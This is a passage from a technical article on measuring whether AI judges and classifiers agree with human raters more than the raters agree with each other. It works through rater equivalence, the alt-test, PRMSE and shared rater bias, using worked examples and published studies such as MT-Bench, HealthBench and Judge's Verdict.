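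If there is a right answer, a larger panel usually comes closer to it, but scoring against the panel can still rank two classifiers wrongly. Resnick and colleagues construct a case in which one classifier is right on 74% of items and another on 64%. The more accurate classifier agrees with single raters slightly more often than the other does (61.5% to 61.4%), but agrees with the majority of three raters slightly less often (63.1% to 63.3%). It does better on borderline items, where 54% of raters give the right label, and slightly worse on clear ones. Taking the majority vote makes the labels on clear items nearly certain to be right but barely improves those on borderline items, so the clear items count for more. These differences are tiny, and the example shows only that such reversals are possible.

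### Certifying a classifier as superhuman

An AI that agrees with human raters more than they agree with each other may be more accurate than they are, but agreement alone doesn't prove it. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) looked for a test that would prove it without the true labels. They calculated the highest accuracy the average annotator could have and the lowest the model could have. If the model's lowest possible accuracy is above the average annotator's highest, the model must be more accurate than the average annotator.

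The annotators' limit comes from their agreement with each other. Two annotators agree at least as often as both are right. If one annotator being right never makes another less likely to be right, then both are right at least as often as the product of their accuracies. It follows that:

average annotator's accuracy ≤ √(average agreement between annotators)

Xu and colleagues prove this for an average that also counts each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves, which raises the limit. They also use a looser version that leaves out these self-comparisons and approaches the strict one as the number of annotators grows.

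The lower limit on the model's accuracy is its agreement with the annotators' combined label, usually a majority vote. Agreement includes items where both are right and items where both give the same wrong label. Xu and colleagues assume that when the combined label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right label than any particular wrong one. On those items, the model then gives the right label at least as often as it repeats the wrong one, so its accuracy is at least as high as its agreement.

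The table applies the test to the AI that is right 90% of the time and raters who are right 80% of the time.

| Raters | AI's agreement with the majority | Raters' limit, looser | Raters' limit, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.817 | 0.825 | 0.887 |
| 5 | 0.854 | 0.825 | 0.863 |
| 7 | 0.873 | 0.825 | 0.852 |

The AI is clearly better than a rater, but it fails both versions of the test with three raters and needs seven to pass the strict one. So when the assumptions hold, failing the test is weak evidence about how good the AI is.

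When the assumptions don't hold, a useless AI can pass. With five of the bored raters, the strict limit is 0.81, and the AI that always answers yes agrees with their majority on 84% of items. If half the items are truly yes, each rater is right exactly half the time, and so is the AI. The first assumption holds because the raters answer independently. The second fails because the AI is right on only 16% of the items that the majority gets wrong. On the rest, the majority has answered yes to an item that is truly no, and so has the AI.

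Xu and colleagues checked both assumptions on two tasks with known answers. Ten online workers named the most common colour or shape in each of 100 images per task. When another worker was right, the probability that a worker was right rose from 0.836 to 0.850 on colours and from 0.542 to 0.586 on shapes. For the second assumption, the weaker of two models was right on 57.9% of the shape images that the combined label got wrong, and the stronger on 89.5%. These percentages match 11 and 17 images out of 19, so the test was small. The models had also learned from computer-generated images with known answers, so they could not have picked up the workers' mistakes.

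The team then applied the test to two language tasks with no answer key. In SST-2, three annotators labeled each sentence as positive or negative. In SNLI, five annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Task | Annotators' limit, looser | Annotators' limit, strict | Best model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.939 | 0.960 | 0.971 (StructBERT) |
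| SNLI | 0.879 | 0.904 | 0.919 (SemBERT) |

Both models passed even the strict version. But when Xu and colleagues accounted for the limited number of test items, their confidence was only 0.62 for StructBERT, compared with 0.9999 for SemBERT. Those figures use the looser limit and rely on both assumptions.

The second assumption is doubtful here because such models usually learn from human labels. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman cite a 2008 study by Reidsma and op den Akker in which a classifier trained on one annotator's labels agreed much better with that annotator than with another. A model that learns its annotators' habits may repeat their mistakes, so it could agree with them more often than it is right. Xu and colleagues recommend checking the assumptions with a small set of labels known to be correct. That is good advice, although the same set could also be used to compare the model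 with the annotators directly, if less precisely.

### GPT-4 and human voters on MT-Bench

A choice between two answers is also a two-way label. If the answers appear in random order and ties don't count, an AI that always picks the first one agrees with people only half the time. Pairwise comparisons therefore avoid the always-yes problem, but ties cause other problems.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). Six chatbots answered MT-Bench's 80 questions, each of which has a follow-up. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, saw two answers at a time and chose the better one or declared a tie. GPT-4, now long outdated, judged the same answers both by comparing two directly and by scoring each separately, with the higher score winning. In the direct comparisons, it judged each pair twice, with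 the order swapped the second time, and a changed verdict counted as a tie.

| Who agrees with one person | First question, ties counted | First question, ties dropped | Follow-up, ties counted | Follow-up, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 63% | 81% | 67% | 82% |
| GPT-4, direct comparison | 66% | 85% | 66% | 85% |
| GPT-4, separate scores | 60% | 85% | 59% | 84% |

Zheng and colleagues emphasised the 85% and 81% figures. Both compare a judge with one randomly chosen person, so they are comparable in that respect. But GPT-4's lead depends on how ties are treated. When ties count, GPT-4 is slightly ahead on the first question and slightly behind on the follow-up if it compares answers directly, and behind on both if it scores them separately.

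Dropping ties probably favours GPT-4's direct comparisons. A GPT-4 verdict that changed with the order of the answers counts as a tie, so its uncertain verdicts are left out. People saw each pair only once, so a vote that would also have changed with the order stays in. The two percentages also come from different sets of answers, because each leaves out the ties of different judges. GPT-4's agreement with people ranged from 70% to nearly 100% depending on how far apart two chatbots were in quality, so even a small difference in which pairs are included could matter.

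Counting ties can put an AI at a disadvantage if it gives ties less often than people do. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), the newer GPT-4.1 gave a tie on only 4.25% of single-turn questions, so it could match very few of the ties that people gave.

If we treat the figures that exclude ties as exact and assume that all choices are equally hard, 81% agreement between people means that a person picks the consensus winner 89% of the time. GPT-4's 85% agreement with people means that it picks that winner 94% of the time, and a judge that always picked it would agree with one person on 89% of choices. If people instead flipped fair coins on the hard choices, the ceiling would be 81%, and GPT-4 could have exceeded it only by luck. Luck is hard to rule out, because the usual 95% interval for the difference, based on 859 and 479 votes, runs from just below zero to about 8 points. The real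 uncertainty is larger, because many votes come from the same people and concern the same questions.

Zheng and colleagues note that agreement between people can be low even when an AI sides with most of them. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs agrees, but an AI that votes A agrees with two of the three people. So they also compared GPT-4 with the majority vote. On the first question, with ties excluded, GPT-4's direct comparisons agreed with the majority 85% of the time, no more often than with individuals. A majority of several independent voters should be easier to match than one person, but there were only about 1.6 votes per comparison, so the "majority" was often one person. They also treated the agreement between people and the majority, 90%, as an upper bound for GPT-4. That figure is inflated because each person's own vote counts toward the majority, just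 as including a rater in the panel mean inflates the rater's agreement with it.

The paper also covers votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous chatbots. GPT-4 agreed with 87% of those votes when ties were excluded. Zheng and colleagues measured agreement between people only on MT-Bench, so the Arena result can't show whether GPT-4 agreed with visitors more than they agreed with each other.

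### HealthBench and physicians' yes/no criteria

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests chatbots on health questions. A model grader, GPT-4.1, decides whether each answer meets a list of criteria. To check the grader, OpenAI collected 60,896 physician grades of 29,511 chatbot responses, on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written health summaries, repeated the check on a sample of 3,000 responses. GPT-4.1 had a macro-F1 of 0.707 against the physicians' grades, almost the same as the 0.709 OpenAI reported.

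The calculation compares GPT-4.1's grade with each physician's grade separately, so no majority vote inflates the result. Each response has about two physician grades, and physicians sometimes disagree, so even a perfect grader would score below 1.

Whether GPT-4.1's score of 0.707 is better than a physician's depends on how well physicians match each other on the same responses and measure. Under the simple model with equally common labels, macro-F1 equals the agreement rate. If physicians were right 80% of the time, they would score 0.68 against each other, and GPT-4.1 would score higher. If they were right 85% of the time, they would score 0.745, and GPT-4.1 would score lower. The scores would be equal if physicians were right about 82% of the time.

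A human agreement figure from another study wouldn't settle this, because physicians find some chatbots' answers harder to grade than others'. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), two separate groups of physicians each answered the same 82,500 yes/no questions about answers from 11 models. For the three models on which the groups agreed most, the macro-F1 between them was below 0.6 in 5.3% to 6.5% of cases. For Claude Opus 4.6, it was below 0.6 in 28.6%. The difficult answers were often plausible but left important details implicit, such as when to seek emergency care.

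*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses majority labels but comes close to a fair comparison. Three physicians and an automated grader made 1,296 yes/no judgements about one model's answers. The grader's kappa with the majority of the three physicians was 0.861. The paper also compared each physician's labels with those of the other two, using a fourth physician's decision where those two disagreed, and the average kappa was 0.810. For yes/no labels, this tie-breaking method gives the same result as a majority of three, provided the fourth physician judges independently. If the fourth physician was more careful than the others, the physicians had the easier comparison, and the grader's lead is slightly understated.

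## Studies and tests that set an AI against human raters

The two kappas are not enough for a hospital to decide whether to replace a physician with the automated grader from the clinical reasoning benchmark. The grader's lead of 0.05 could be due to chance, and it has no obvious practical meaning. Several tests address these problems. One converts an AI's agreement into a number of human raters, another gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the AI can replace a rater, and a third estimates how far the AI's scores are from the true scores.

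### How many raters an AI is worth

Resnick and colleagues express a classifier's performance as its rater equivalence. This is the size of the smallest panel of people whose combined judgement predicts a further rater's labels as well as the classifier does. The steps are:

1. Set one rater's labels aside and measure how well the AI predicts them.
2. Measure how well one other rater's labels predict them.
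3. Do the same for panels of two, three or more raters, combining each panel's labels into a single prediction.
4. Repeat with other raters set aside, average the results for each panel size, and find the size that matches the AI.

An AI's rater equivalence can be a fraction, because its score usually falls between those of two panel sizes. In an example from Resnick and colleagues, the classifier does slightly worse than a panel of two, so its rater equivalence is 1.96.

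For numerical scores, the basic model gives a formula. The mean of k raters correlates with a further rater at √(ρk × ρ1), and an AI does so at q × √ρ1, where q is its correlation with the true scores. The two are equal when ρk = q². Combining this with the Spearman-Brown formula gives:

rater equivalence = q² / (1 − q²) × (1 − ρ1) / ρ1

The AI from the opening example has a q of 0.80 and the teachers have a ρ1 of 0.50, so the AI is equivalent to 0.64 / 0.36 × 1 = 1.8 teachers. The same AI would be equivalent to 18 raters with a ρ1 of 0.09, but only 0.4 of a rater with a ρ1 of 0.80. A high rater equivalence can therefore come from noisy raters as well as from a good AI.

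The panel can come from a different group than the rater whose labels it predicts. For example, a professor could test whether an AI or students grading each other's work come closer to the professor's own grades.

A poor method of combining a panel's labels also makes the AI look better, because the panel's predictions are worse than they could be. Resnick and colleagues use a method that estimates the probability of each possible next label from the labels given so far. They prove that this method is the best under cross-entropy, a common scoring rule that rewards a prediction for giving high probability to the label the rater actually chose.

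Rater equivalence measures how well an AI predicts raters, so it can't detect an AI that repeats their mistakes. That matters less for questions of opinion. But when there is a right answer that nobody has recorded, and a mistake on an obvious item does no more harm than one on a borderline item, Resnick and colleagues find no way of scoring against human labels that they can justify in theory. They recommend getting the right answers for at least some items where possible, such as biopsy results for suspected tumours.

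### Whether an AI can replace one rater

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that ends in a yes or no. It needs at least three annotators, and they recommend between 50 and 100 items. The test, which they call the alt-test, works as follows:

1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each item, measure how close the AI's label is to the remaining annotators' labels, and how close the left-out annotator's label is.
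3. Find the share of items on which the AI is at least as close as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator is at least as close as the AI. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the AI's share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance, ε.
5. Repeat for every annotator, correcting for the number of tests. The AI passes if it wins against at least half of them.

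The allowance reflects the lower cost of AI labels. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. Suppose an expert's label is at least as close to the other experts' labels as the AI's is on 85% of items, and the AI's is at least as close as the expert's on 70%. The difference is 0.15, which is within the 0.2 allowance, so with enough items the AI wins against that expert. An AI that passes can therefore be worse than the people it replaces, and the test is most lenient when those people are experts.

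Calderon and colleagues tested six LLMs, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one LLM passed with some style of prompt. Success varied even within a dataset. On images of skin lesions, the LLMs passed on questions about colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

No LLM given plain instructions passed the alt-test on data from MT-Bench. GPT-4 had earlier agreed with people on MT-Bench more than they agreed with each other, once ties were dropped. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the alt-test data included ties and had only about 82 items per annotator.

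The results for SummEval, a set of summaries rated by experts, show a weakness in the test. The small model Mistral-7B was at least as close to the other experts as the left-out expert was on 62% of items, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. But Mistral-7B's scores correlated with the human scores at only 0.12, and GPT-4o's at 0.54. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to some scores being much more common than others, and they offer a modified test for such data. Like the AI that always answers yes, a model that nearly always gives the most common score can be close to the experts on most items.

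An AI provably gets the best possible result on the alt-test if it always gives the annotators' majority label or, for scores, their average. The test therefore rewards closeness to the consensus, whether or not the consensus is right.

### Opposite verdicts from the same marks

The two tests can disagree. Suppose three teachers and an AI mark six essays out of 10:

| Essay | Teacher A | Teacher B | Teacher C | AI |
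|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| 5 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| 6 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 6 |

The AI gives the teachers' average mark to the first five essays but badly undermarks the sixth.

The alt-test first leaves out Teacher A. On essay 1, the other teachers' average is 3.5, and the AI is 0.5 away from it while Teacher A is 1.5 away. The AI is also closer on essays 3 and 4, the two tie on essays 2 and 5, and Teacher A is closer on essay 6. The AI is therefore at least as close on five of the six essays, and Teacher A on three. The counts are the same for Teacher B, but Teacher C is at least as close on only two. Six essays are too few for a significance test, but if the same pattern held over 60, the AI would win against all three teachers, even with no allowance.

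To find the AI's rater equivalence, we can set one teacher aside and score each prediction by its squared distance from that teacher's mark. The average squared distance is 2.00 when one teacher predicts another and 1.50 when the average of two teachers predicts the third. The AI's average is 2.17, so its rater equivalence is less than one teacher.

The alt-test counts the sixth essay as one loss, however large the miss, but squaring the distances gives that miss more weight than the other five essays combined. With plain distances, the AI's average is 1.06, against 1.33 for one teacher and 1.00 for two, which makes it equivalent to about 1.8 teachers. Whether a school should accept this AI depends on how much harm a rare but serious mistake would do, which neither test measures.

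### When each person labels only a few items

The alt-test compares an AI with particular people, so each person has to label many of the same items, but crowdworkers often label only a few. Omar, Dror and colleagues, including Calderon and Reichart, adapted the test for this situation in *AltRA-Test* (2026).

The procedure draws a random sample of items, with repeats allowed, and three human labels for each item. It then replaces one of the three with the AI's label and measures how much Krippendorff's alpha changes. This is repeated for many samples. The AI passes if, in at least 95% of them, alpha rises or falls by less than 10% of the human disagreement, defined as 1 minus alpha.

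Three human labels form three pairs. After the AI replaces one person, one pair is still human and the other two include the AI. Agreement therefore rises roughly when the AI agrees with people more than they agree with each other. If we treat alpha as a correlation, the AI in the opening example would raise the teachers' average agreement from 0.50 to (0.50 + 0.57 + 0.57) / 3 = 0.55. The margin would allow a fall to 0.45. An AI that correlated at only 0.43 with each teacher would lower the average to about 0.453, so it could still pass with enough essays.

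Omar and colleagues tested 18 LLMs on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With one standard style of prompt, LLMs passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations and raised agreement in 49 of those 71. Results varied greatly by task. Every LLM tested on restaurant reviews passed, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness. Human alpha on that dataset was 0.90, and replacing one label with even the best LLM's lowered it to 0.61.

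One dataset, CIFAR-10H, also has known right answers, and a typical person gets 94% of its images right. Eight of the nine combinations of LLM and prompt that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test can identify accurate raters when a task has a clear right answer, but it doesn't show how the test performs on essays or legal arguments.

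Passing the test means little when human raters hardly agree with each other. In simulations, an AI that answered at random sometimes passed when human alpha was below 0.1, because so much disagreement makes the margin wide. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

An AI passes a different test, the Statistical Turing Test, only if it leaves agreement among raters about the same, so an AI that raises agreement can fail. This test suits a researcher who wants to preserve the range of human opinion, but not a school that wants accurate marks.

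### How close an AI's scores are to the true scores

Another measure estimates how far an AI's scores are from the raters' true scores. It is called proportional reduction in mean squared error, or PRMSE. The statistician Shelby Haberman developed it for educational testing, and Anastassia Loukina and colleagues recommended it for scoring software in 2020. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) uses it alongside QWK to evaluate AI graders of schoolwork, because QWK treats the human mark as correct and penalises the AI for every departure from it. With T for the true score and A for the AI's score, the formula is:

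PRMSE = 1 − average of (T − A)² / variance of T

A perfect grader scores 1. A grader that gives every essay the average true score gets 0.

Two human marks per essay are enough to estimate the result. Take the two teachers from the opening example:

1. The average squared difference between their marks is 1.0. Half of that, 0.50, is one teacher's error variance.
2. Each teacher's marks have a variance of 1.0. Subtracting 0.50 leaves 0.50 as the variance of the true scores.
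3. Suppose the average squared difference between the AI's scores and one teacher's marks is 0.68. The teacher's errors account for 0.50 of this, so the AI's average squared distance from the true scores is 0.18.
4. PRMSE is 1 − 0.18 / 0.50 = 0.64.

Only some of the essays need a second mark, because its purpose is to estimate the error variance.

Here PRMSE equals q², or 0.64, because the AI's scores have the right average and the best spread for predicting true scores. If the AI marked every essay half a point too harshly, its average squared distance would rise to 0.43 and PRMSE would fall to 0.14, but q would still be 0.80 because subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change a correlation.

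A school that compares an AI's PRMSE with a teacher's should first adjust the teacher's marks. In this example, the unadjusted marks have a PRMSE of 0 because their error variance is as large as the variance of the true scores. Moving each mark halfway toward the class average raises the PRMSE to 0.50 without changing the ranking. Software trained to minimise squared error makes this adjustment automatically, so the school should compare the AI's 0.64 with the teacher's 0.50.

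PRMSE has no rule for deciding whether an AI is good enough. Its estimate also relies on the AI's errors being unrelated to the raters' errors. If they are related, step 3 subtracts too much and PRMSE comes out too high.

### Fifty-four AI judges and three annotators

*Judge's Verdict*, by researchers at NVIDIA, is a large study in which some AIs agreed with people more than people agreed with each other. Three annotators and 54 LLMs scored 1,994 answers to questions by comparing each with a reference answer. Kappa between pairs of annotators averaged 0.801. The paper classes four LLMs as "super-consistent", meaning their agreement with the annotators was more than one standard deviation above the human average (a z-score above 1 in the table).

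| LLM | Average kappa with one annotator | Difference from 0.801 | z-score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.813 | +0.012 | 1.45 | Super-consistent |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.812 | +0.011 | 1.34 | Super-consistent |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.811 | +0.010 | 1.43 | Super-consistent |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.806 | +0.005 | 0.90 | Human-like |
| Bagel 34B | 0.804 | +0.003 | 1.01 | Super-consistent |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.792 | −0.009 | 0.41 | Human-like |

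AIs and people are compared against the same target, but the AIs' leads are tiny. With 1,994 items, the usual 95% interval around a single kappa of 0.80 is about ±0.025, twice the largest lead. The difference between two kappas from the same items can be estimated more precisely, but the paper gives no interval for it. The leading LLMs are also the best of 54, and the best results in a large group tend to include some luck.

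The z-scores are hard to reconcile with the kappas. GPT-4.1 agreed with the annotators less than they agreed with each other, yet its z-score is positive. GPT-4.5 has a higher kappa than Bagel but a lower z-score. According to the paper, the human average changes with the LLM in the group, but its formula uses only the kappas between humans, which can't depend on the LLM. The published z-scores would fit a human average of about 0.78. The kappas are a better guide, and they show five LLMs agreeing with the annotators more than the annotators agreed with each other.

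Even with a consistent formula, the standard deviation would be unreliable, because it comes from only three pairs of annotators. If the three kappas were independent, the true spread could be anywhere from about 0.6 to nearly 8 times the estimate. But they aren't independent, because each annotator is in two of the three pairs, so one unusual annotator affects two of the kappas. Bagel's z-score of 1.01 is too close to the cut-off of 1 to put Bagel in a different class from GPT-4.5.

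Each LLM scored every answer twice, with different prompts, and the study averaged the two scores, which removes some of the LLM's random error. Each annotator gave only one score per answer, so the averaging could have favored the LLMs. But the annotators trained on the same model examples and had weekly evaluation sessions, which may have made them agree more than people working alone would.

The four LLMs that wrote the answers were also among the 54 judges, so they judged some of their own work. One of them, Mixtral 8x22B, came first, while the other three had kappas of 0.798, 0.756 and 0.730, all below the human figure. If Mixtral favoured its own answers more than the annotators did, that would normally lower its agreement with them, so the overlap probably doesn't explain its lead. A simple check would be to leave out each judge's own answers.

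### An AI judge of generated images

In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026) studied whether image generators benefit from writing a plan before they draw. An AI judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored each image from 0 to 2 on how well it matched a description. To check the judge, four annotators scored 168 of the images without seeing its scores.

| Comparison | AI judge | Annotators | Same target? |
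|---|---|---|---|
| QWK with one annotator | 0.532 to 0.581 | 0.531 on average | Yes |
| Correlation with a panel mean | 0.698 (mean of four) | 0.587 to 0.657 (mean of the other three) | Nearly |
| QWK with the majority of four | 0.729 | 0.531 on average, between individuals | No |

The paper emphasises the 0.729, which it describes as higher than any human pair, but that comparison is mismatched. In the matched comparison, the judge's average QWK with an individual human rater was 0.556, only 0.025 above the human average.

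The judge has a small advantage in the correlations with panel means, because its panel had four members and each annotator's had three. With a ρ1 of 0.53, a panel of three would lower the judge's correlation from 0.698 to about 0.68, still above the highest annotator's 0.657. But with only 168 images, the usual 95% interval for a correlation of 0.55 runs from about 0.43 to 0.65, so the judge's lead could be due to chance.

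Part of the judge's lead may also come from compromise between the annotators' scores, as in Richie and colleagues' simulations. The annotators' average scores ranged from 0.82 to 1.26. Xu, Zeng and Zhao found that the judge's average was within 0.07 of the average annotator's, after correcting for how they had sampled the images.

Another problem is that the team chose equal numbers of images that the judge had scored 0, 1 and 2. If this makes the judge's scores vary more than they normally would, it raises the judge's agreement with people more than it raises people's agreement with each other. Suppose both correlations are normally 0.50. If the variance of the judge's scores is 50% higher in the sample, the judge's correlation with people rises to 0.58 and people's correlation with each other rises to 0.56, so sampling alone gives the judge a lead of 0.02.

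The sampling could also have put the judge at a disadvantage. For images made without a plan, the judge had given 89 scores of 0, 51 of 1 and 60 of 2, which vary slightly more than an equal split among the three scores would. For images made from the best descriptions, its scores averaged 1.51, so they probably varied less. A random sample of images would have removed this uncertainty.

A second experiment found a bias that these agreement figures did not show. Two annotators scored images for 40 new prompts. The judge rated images made from a short reference description 0.38 points higher than images made from the generator's own, longer plan, but the annotators rated them only 0.03 points higher. Xu, Zeng and Zhao therefore dropped the claim that the short description was better. An AI can match individual raters about as well as they match each other and still be wrong about the difference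 a study is meant to measure.

### Law exams and research papers

In a 2024 study by Hufeld, 23 graders marked the same 15 German law exams, and the highest and lowest grades for an exam differed by 6.5 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 18. In *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), six AI judges graded 45 solutions to German law exam questions. People wrote 15 of the solutions alone and 15 with AI help, and LLMs wrote the other 15. Three reviewers from a group of five also graded each solution, without knowing who or what had written it.

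The main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, correlated at 0.76 with the mean of the three reviewers. The mean's reported reliability of 0.84 implies a single-reviewer reliability (ρ1) of 0.64. A fourth reviewer would then be expected to correlate with the mean at √(0.64 × 0.84) = 0.73, slightly lower than the judge did. This estimate is rough because the reliability figure counts differences in reviewers' strictness as error, while a correlation ignores them.

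Nagl and colleagues also applied the alt-test with an allowance of 0.15. On solutions by people, GPT-5.4-mini won against three of the five reviewers, a winning rate of 0.60, and passed. Claude Opus 4.7 got the same result, while two other judges won against two reviewers and failed. Passing and failing therefore differed by one reviewer, and the 95% interval for GPT-5.4-mini's winning rate runs from 0.15 to 0.95, so Nagl and colleagues describe the result as promising but not established.

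GPT-5.4-mini's winning rate was 0 on solutions by LLMs. Its correlation with the reviewers also fell, from 0.76 to 0.64, so it may be worse at grading these solutions. But each reviewer graded only about nine of them on average, far fewer than the 50 to 100 that Calderon and colleagues recommend, so even a good judge could easily fail the test.

The study also compared the judges' grades with those of the person who wrote each exam question, using an allowance of 0.20. Nagl and colleagues call this stricter, but a larger allowance makes the test easier for the AI.

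Jiang and Ng's AI reviewer of research papers is worth 1.1 human reviewers by the formula for rater equivalence. But their sample was so small that, even if the human figure were exact, the AI could be worth anywhere from 0.3 to 3.5 human reviewers.

The same formula gives similar results for the other studies, treating kappa and QWK as correlations:

| Study | Items | Human figure | AI figure | Rater equivalence |
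|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's Verdict (best of 54 judges) | 1,994 | 0.801 | 0.813 | 1.2 |
| Xu, Zeng and Zhao | 168 | 0.531 | 0.556 | 1.2 |
| Nagl and colleagues | 45 | 0.73 (estimated) | 0.76 | 1.3 |
| Jiang and Ng | 147 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 1.1 |

If we take the figures at face value, the AI in each of the four studies is worth slightly more than one human rater and clearly less than two. A school or journal that now averages two people's scores would probably lose accuracy by replacing both with one of these AIs.

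### What readers need to judge such a claim

Anyone who claims that an AI agrees with human raters more than they agree with each other should report the number of raters, per item and in total, and measure the AI and the raters against the same target. They should also make the raw scores available, since the six essays above show that the choice of measure can reverse the result.

The claim also needs a margin of error that covers both items and raters. Most cover only the items, which treats the study's raters as the only ones who matter. Suppose a school employs several of the careful and careless teachers from earlier (reliabilities 0.67 and 0.33) and tests an AI with a q of 0.70 against three of them.

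| Teachers in the study | Average human-human correlation | AI's average correlation with a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Two careful, one careless | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| One careful, two careless | 0.43 | 0.46 |

The AI loses to the first group and beats the second. More essays would make each result more precise, but the school would need more teachers in the study to know which result to expect from its other teachers. Researchers can estimate how much the result depends on the choice of raters by repeatedly drawing random sets of raters as well as items, but three raters are too few for this to work well. If three names are drawn with repeats allowed, all three people appear in only 6 of the 27 possible draws.

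Publishing every score with an anonymous code for the rater would let readers do these calculations themselves. Omar and colleagues note that many datasets leave out who gave each label, so it is impossible to tell whether an AI's lead comes from one careless annotator.

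## Errors raters share and standards on which they differ

An AI may be a poor grader even when a study reports every figure a reader needs and shows a clear lead for the AI. The case for the AI assumes that the human raters' scores have nothing in common except the real quality of the items, and that all their differences are random error. Either assumption can fail without changing the correlation of 0.50 between the two teachers in the opening example.

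### When raters make the same mistakes

Suppose every teacher gives extra marks for neat handwriting, which has nothing to do with how good an essay is. A mark then has three parts:

X_ij = Q_i + S_i + e_ij

Q_i is the essay's real quality and e_ij is random error, as before. S_i is the shared error, which varies by essay but is the same for every teacher. Let the three parts be unrelated, with variances of 0.2 for quality, 0.3 for shared error and 0.5 for random error. A teacher's marks then have a variance of 1.0.

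Two teachers' marks have quality and shared error in common, so their covariance is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. Each teacher's marks have a standard deviation of 1.0, so the correlation between the two teachers' marks is 0.50. Only the quality component of a teacher's marks varies with real quality, so the covariance between marks and real quality is 0.2. The standard deviation of quality is √0.2, or 0.447, so the correlation is 0.2 / 0.447 = 0.45.

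Suppose one AI scores only neatness, so its score is S. Its covariance with a teacher's marks is 0.3 and its standard deviation is √0.3, or 0.548, so it correlates with each teacher at 0.3 / 0.548 = 0.55. Its correlation with quality is zero. A second AI gives every essay its real quality, Q, so its correlation with each teacher is the same as the teacher's correlation with quality, 0.45.

| Grader | Correlation with one teacher | Correlation with real quality |
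|---|---|---|
| Another teacher | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| AI that scores only neatness | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| AI that scores only quality | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| AI that gives the true score | 0.71 | 0.63 |

A school that chose between the first two AIs by their agreement with teachers would pick the one whose grades are unrelated to quality. It would also conclude that the perfect grader was worse than a teacher.

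The earlier condition for out-agreeing, q > √ρ1, still predicts agreement correctly. The true score includes the shared error, so it equals Q + S. The neatness AI correlates with it at 0.77, above the required 0.71, and the quality AI at only 0.63. The neatness AI is therefore closer to the consensus than a teacher is, but handwriting accounts for 60% of the variance in that consensus.

More reliable raters make this problem worse for an accurate AI. An AI that scores quality perfectly agrees with a rater less than two raters agree with each other whenever quality accounts for a smaller share of the true-score variance than ρ1. This happens when shared error accounts for more than half of that variance if ρ1 is 0.50, or more than a fifth if ρ1 is 0.80.

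The example is extreme because it assumes neatness is unrelated to quality. If the two correlated at 0.30, perhaps because careful students both write neatly and argue well, the neatness AI's scores would correlate at 0.30 with quality. That AI would still agree with a teacher more than another teacher does (0.64 compared with 0.56). The quality AI would agree with a teacher about as much as teachers agree with each other, at 0.57.

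A school can't tell from the marks alone which situation it is in. If quality had a variance of 0.5 and there were no shared error, the teachers' marks would still correlate at 0.50. To find out, the school needs a measure of quality that doesn't come from these teachers' marks.

### Larger panels and corrected correlations

Averaging more teachers' marks cancels only the random error. The shared error is the same in every mark, so averaging leaves it unchanged.

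| Teachers in the panel | Share of the panel mean's variance due to neatness | Neatness AI with the panel mean | Quality AI with the panel mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 45% | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 55% | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| No limit | 60% | 0.77 | 0.63 |

The last column also gives the panel mean's correlation with quality. Averaging raises this correlation from 0.45 to 0.63, so a panel grades better than one teacher, but adding more teachers cannot raise it above 0.63. The neatness AI stays ahead throughout, and its lead grows from 0.10 to 0.14.

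Correcting for attenuation has the same limitation, because it also removes only the effect of random error. Dividing the two AIs' correlations with a teacher by √0.50 gives 0.77 for the neatness AI and 0.63 for the quality AI. These are their correct correlations with the true score, but their correlations with quality are 0 and 1, respectively. An AI that gave every essay its true score would have a corrected correlation of 1 with the teachers but a correlation of 0.63 with quality.

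A corrected correlation can even overstate how close an AI is to the consensus if the AI shares errors with the study's raters that most other raters don't make. This could happen if the AI trained on the marks of the study's raters, for example. The AI in the opening example has a q of 0.80 and correlates at 0.57 with each teacher. If its errors correlated at 0.27 with one teacher's errors, its correlation with that teacher would rise to 0.68. The corrected correlation would then be 0.96, although q would still be 0.80.

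Beigman Klebanov and Beigman describe a 2008 study in which Reidsma and Carletta tested classifiers against labels with different kinds of mistakes. When the human coder used one label too often, the classifier's measured accuracy was often higher than its real accuracy, because both overused the same label. When the coder's mistakes were random, measured accuracy was often lower than real accuracy, because the classifier didn't repeat them. If the coder and classifier share a bias, correcting for random mistakes would therefore raise an accuracy figure that is already too high.

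### Whether shared bias lowers the ceiling

Uto warns that if raters share biases, the highest agreement an ideal AI can reach may be lower than the estimated ceiling, because averaging their ratings doesn't remove those biases. Whether it is lower depends on what the AI predicts.

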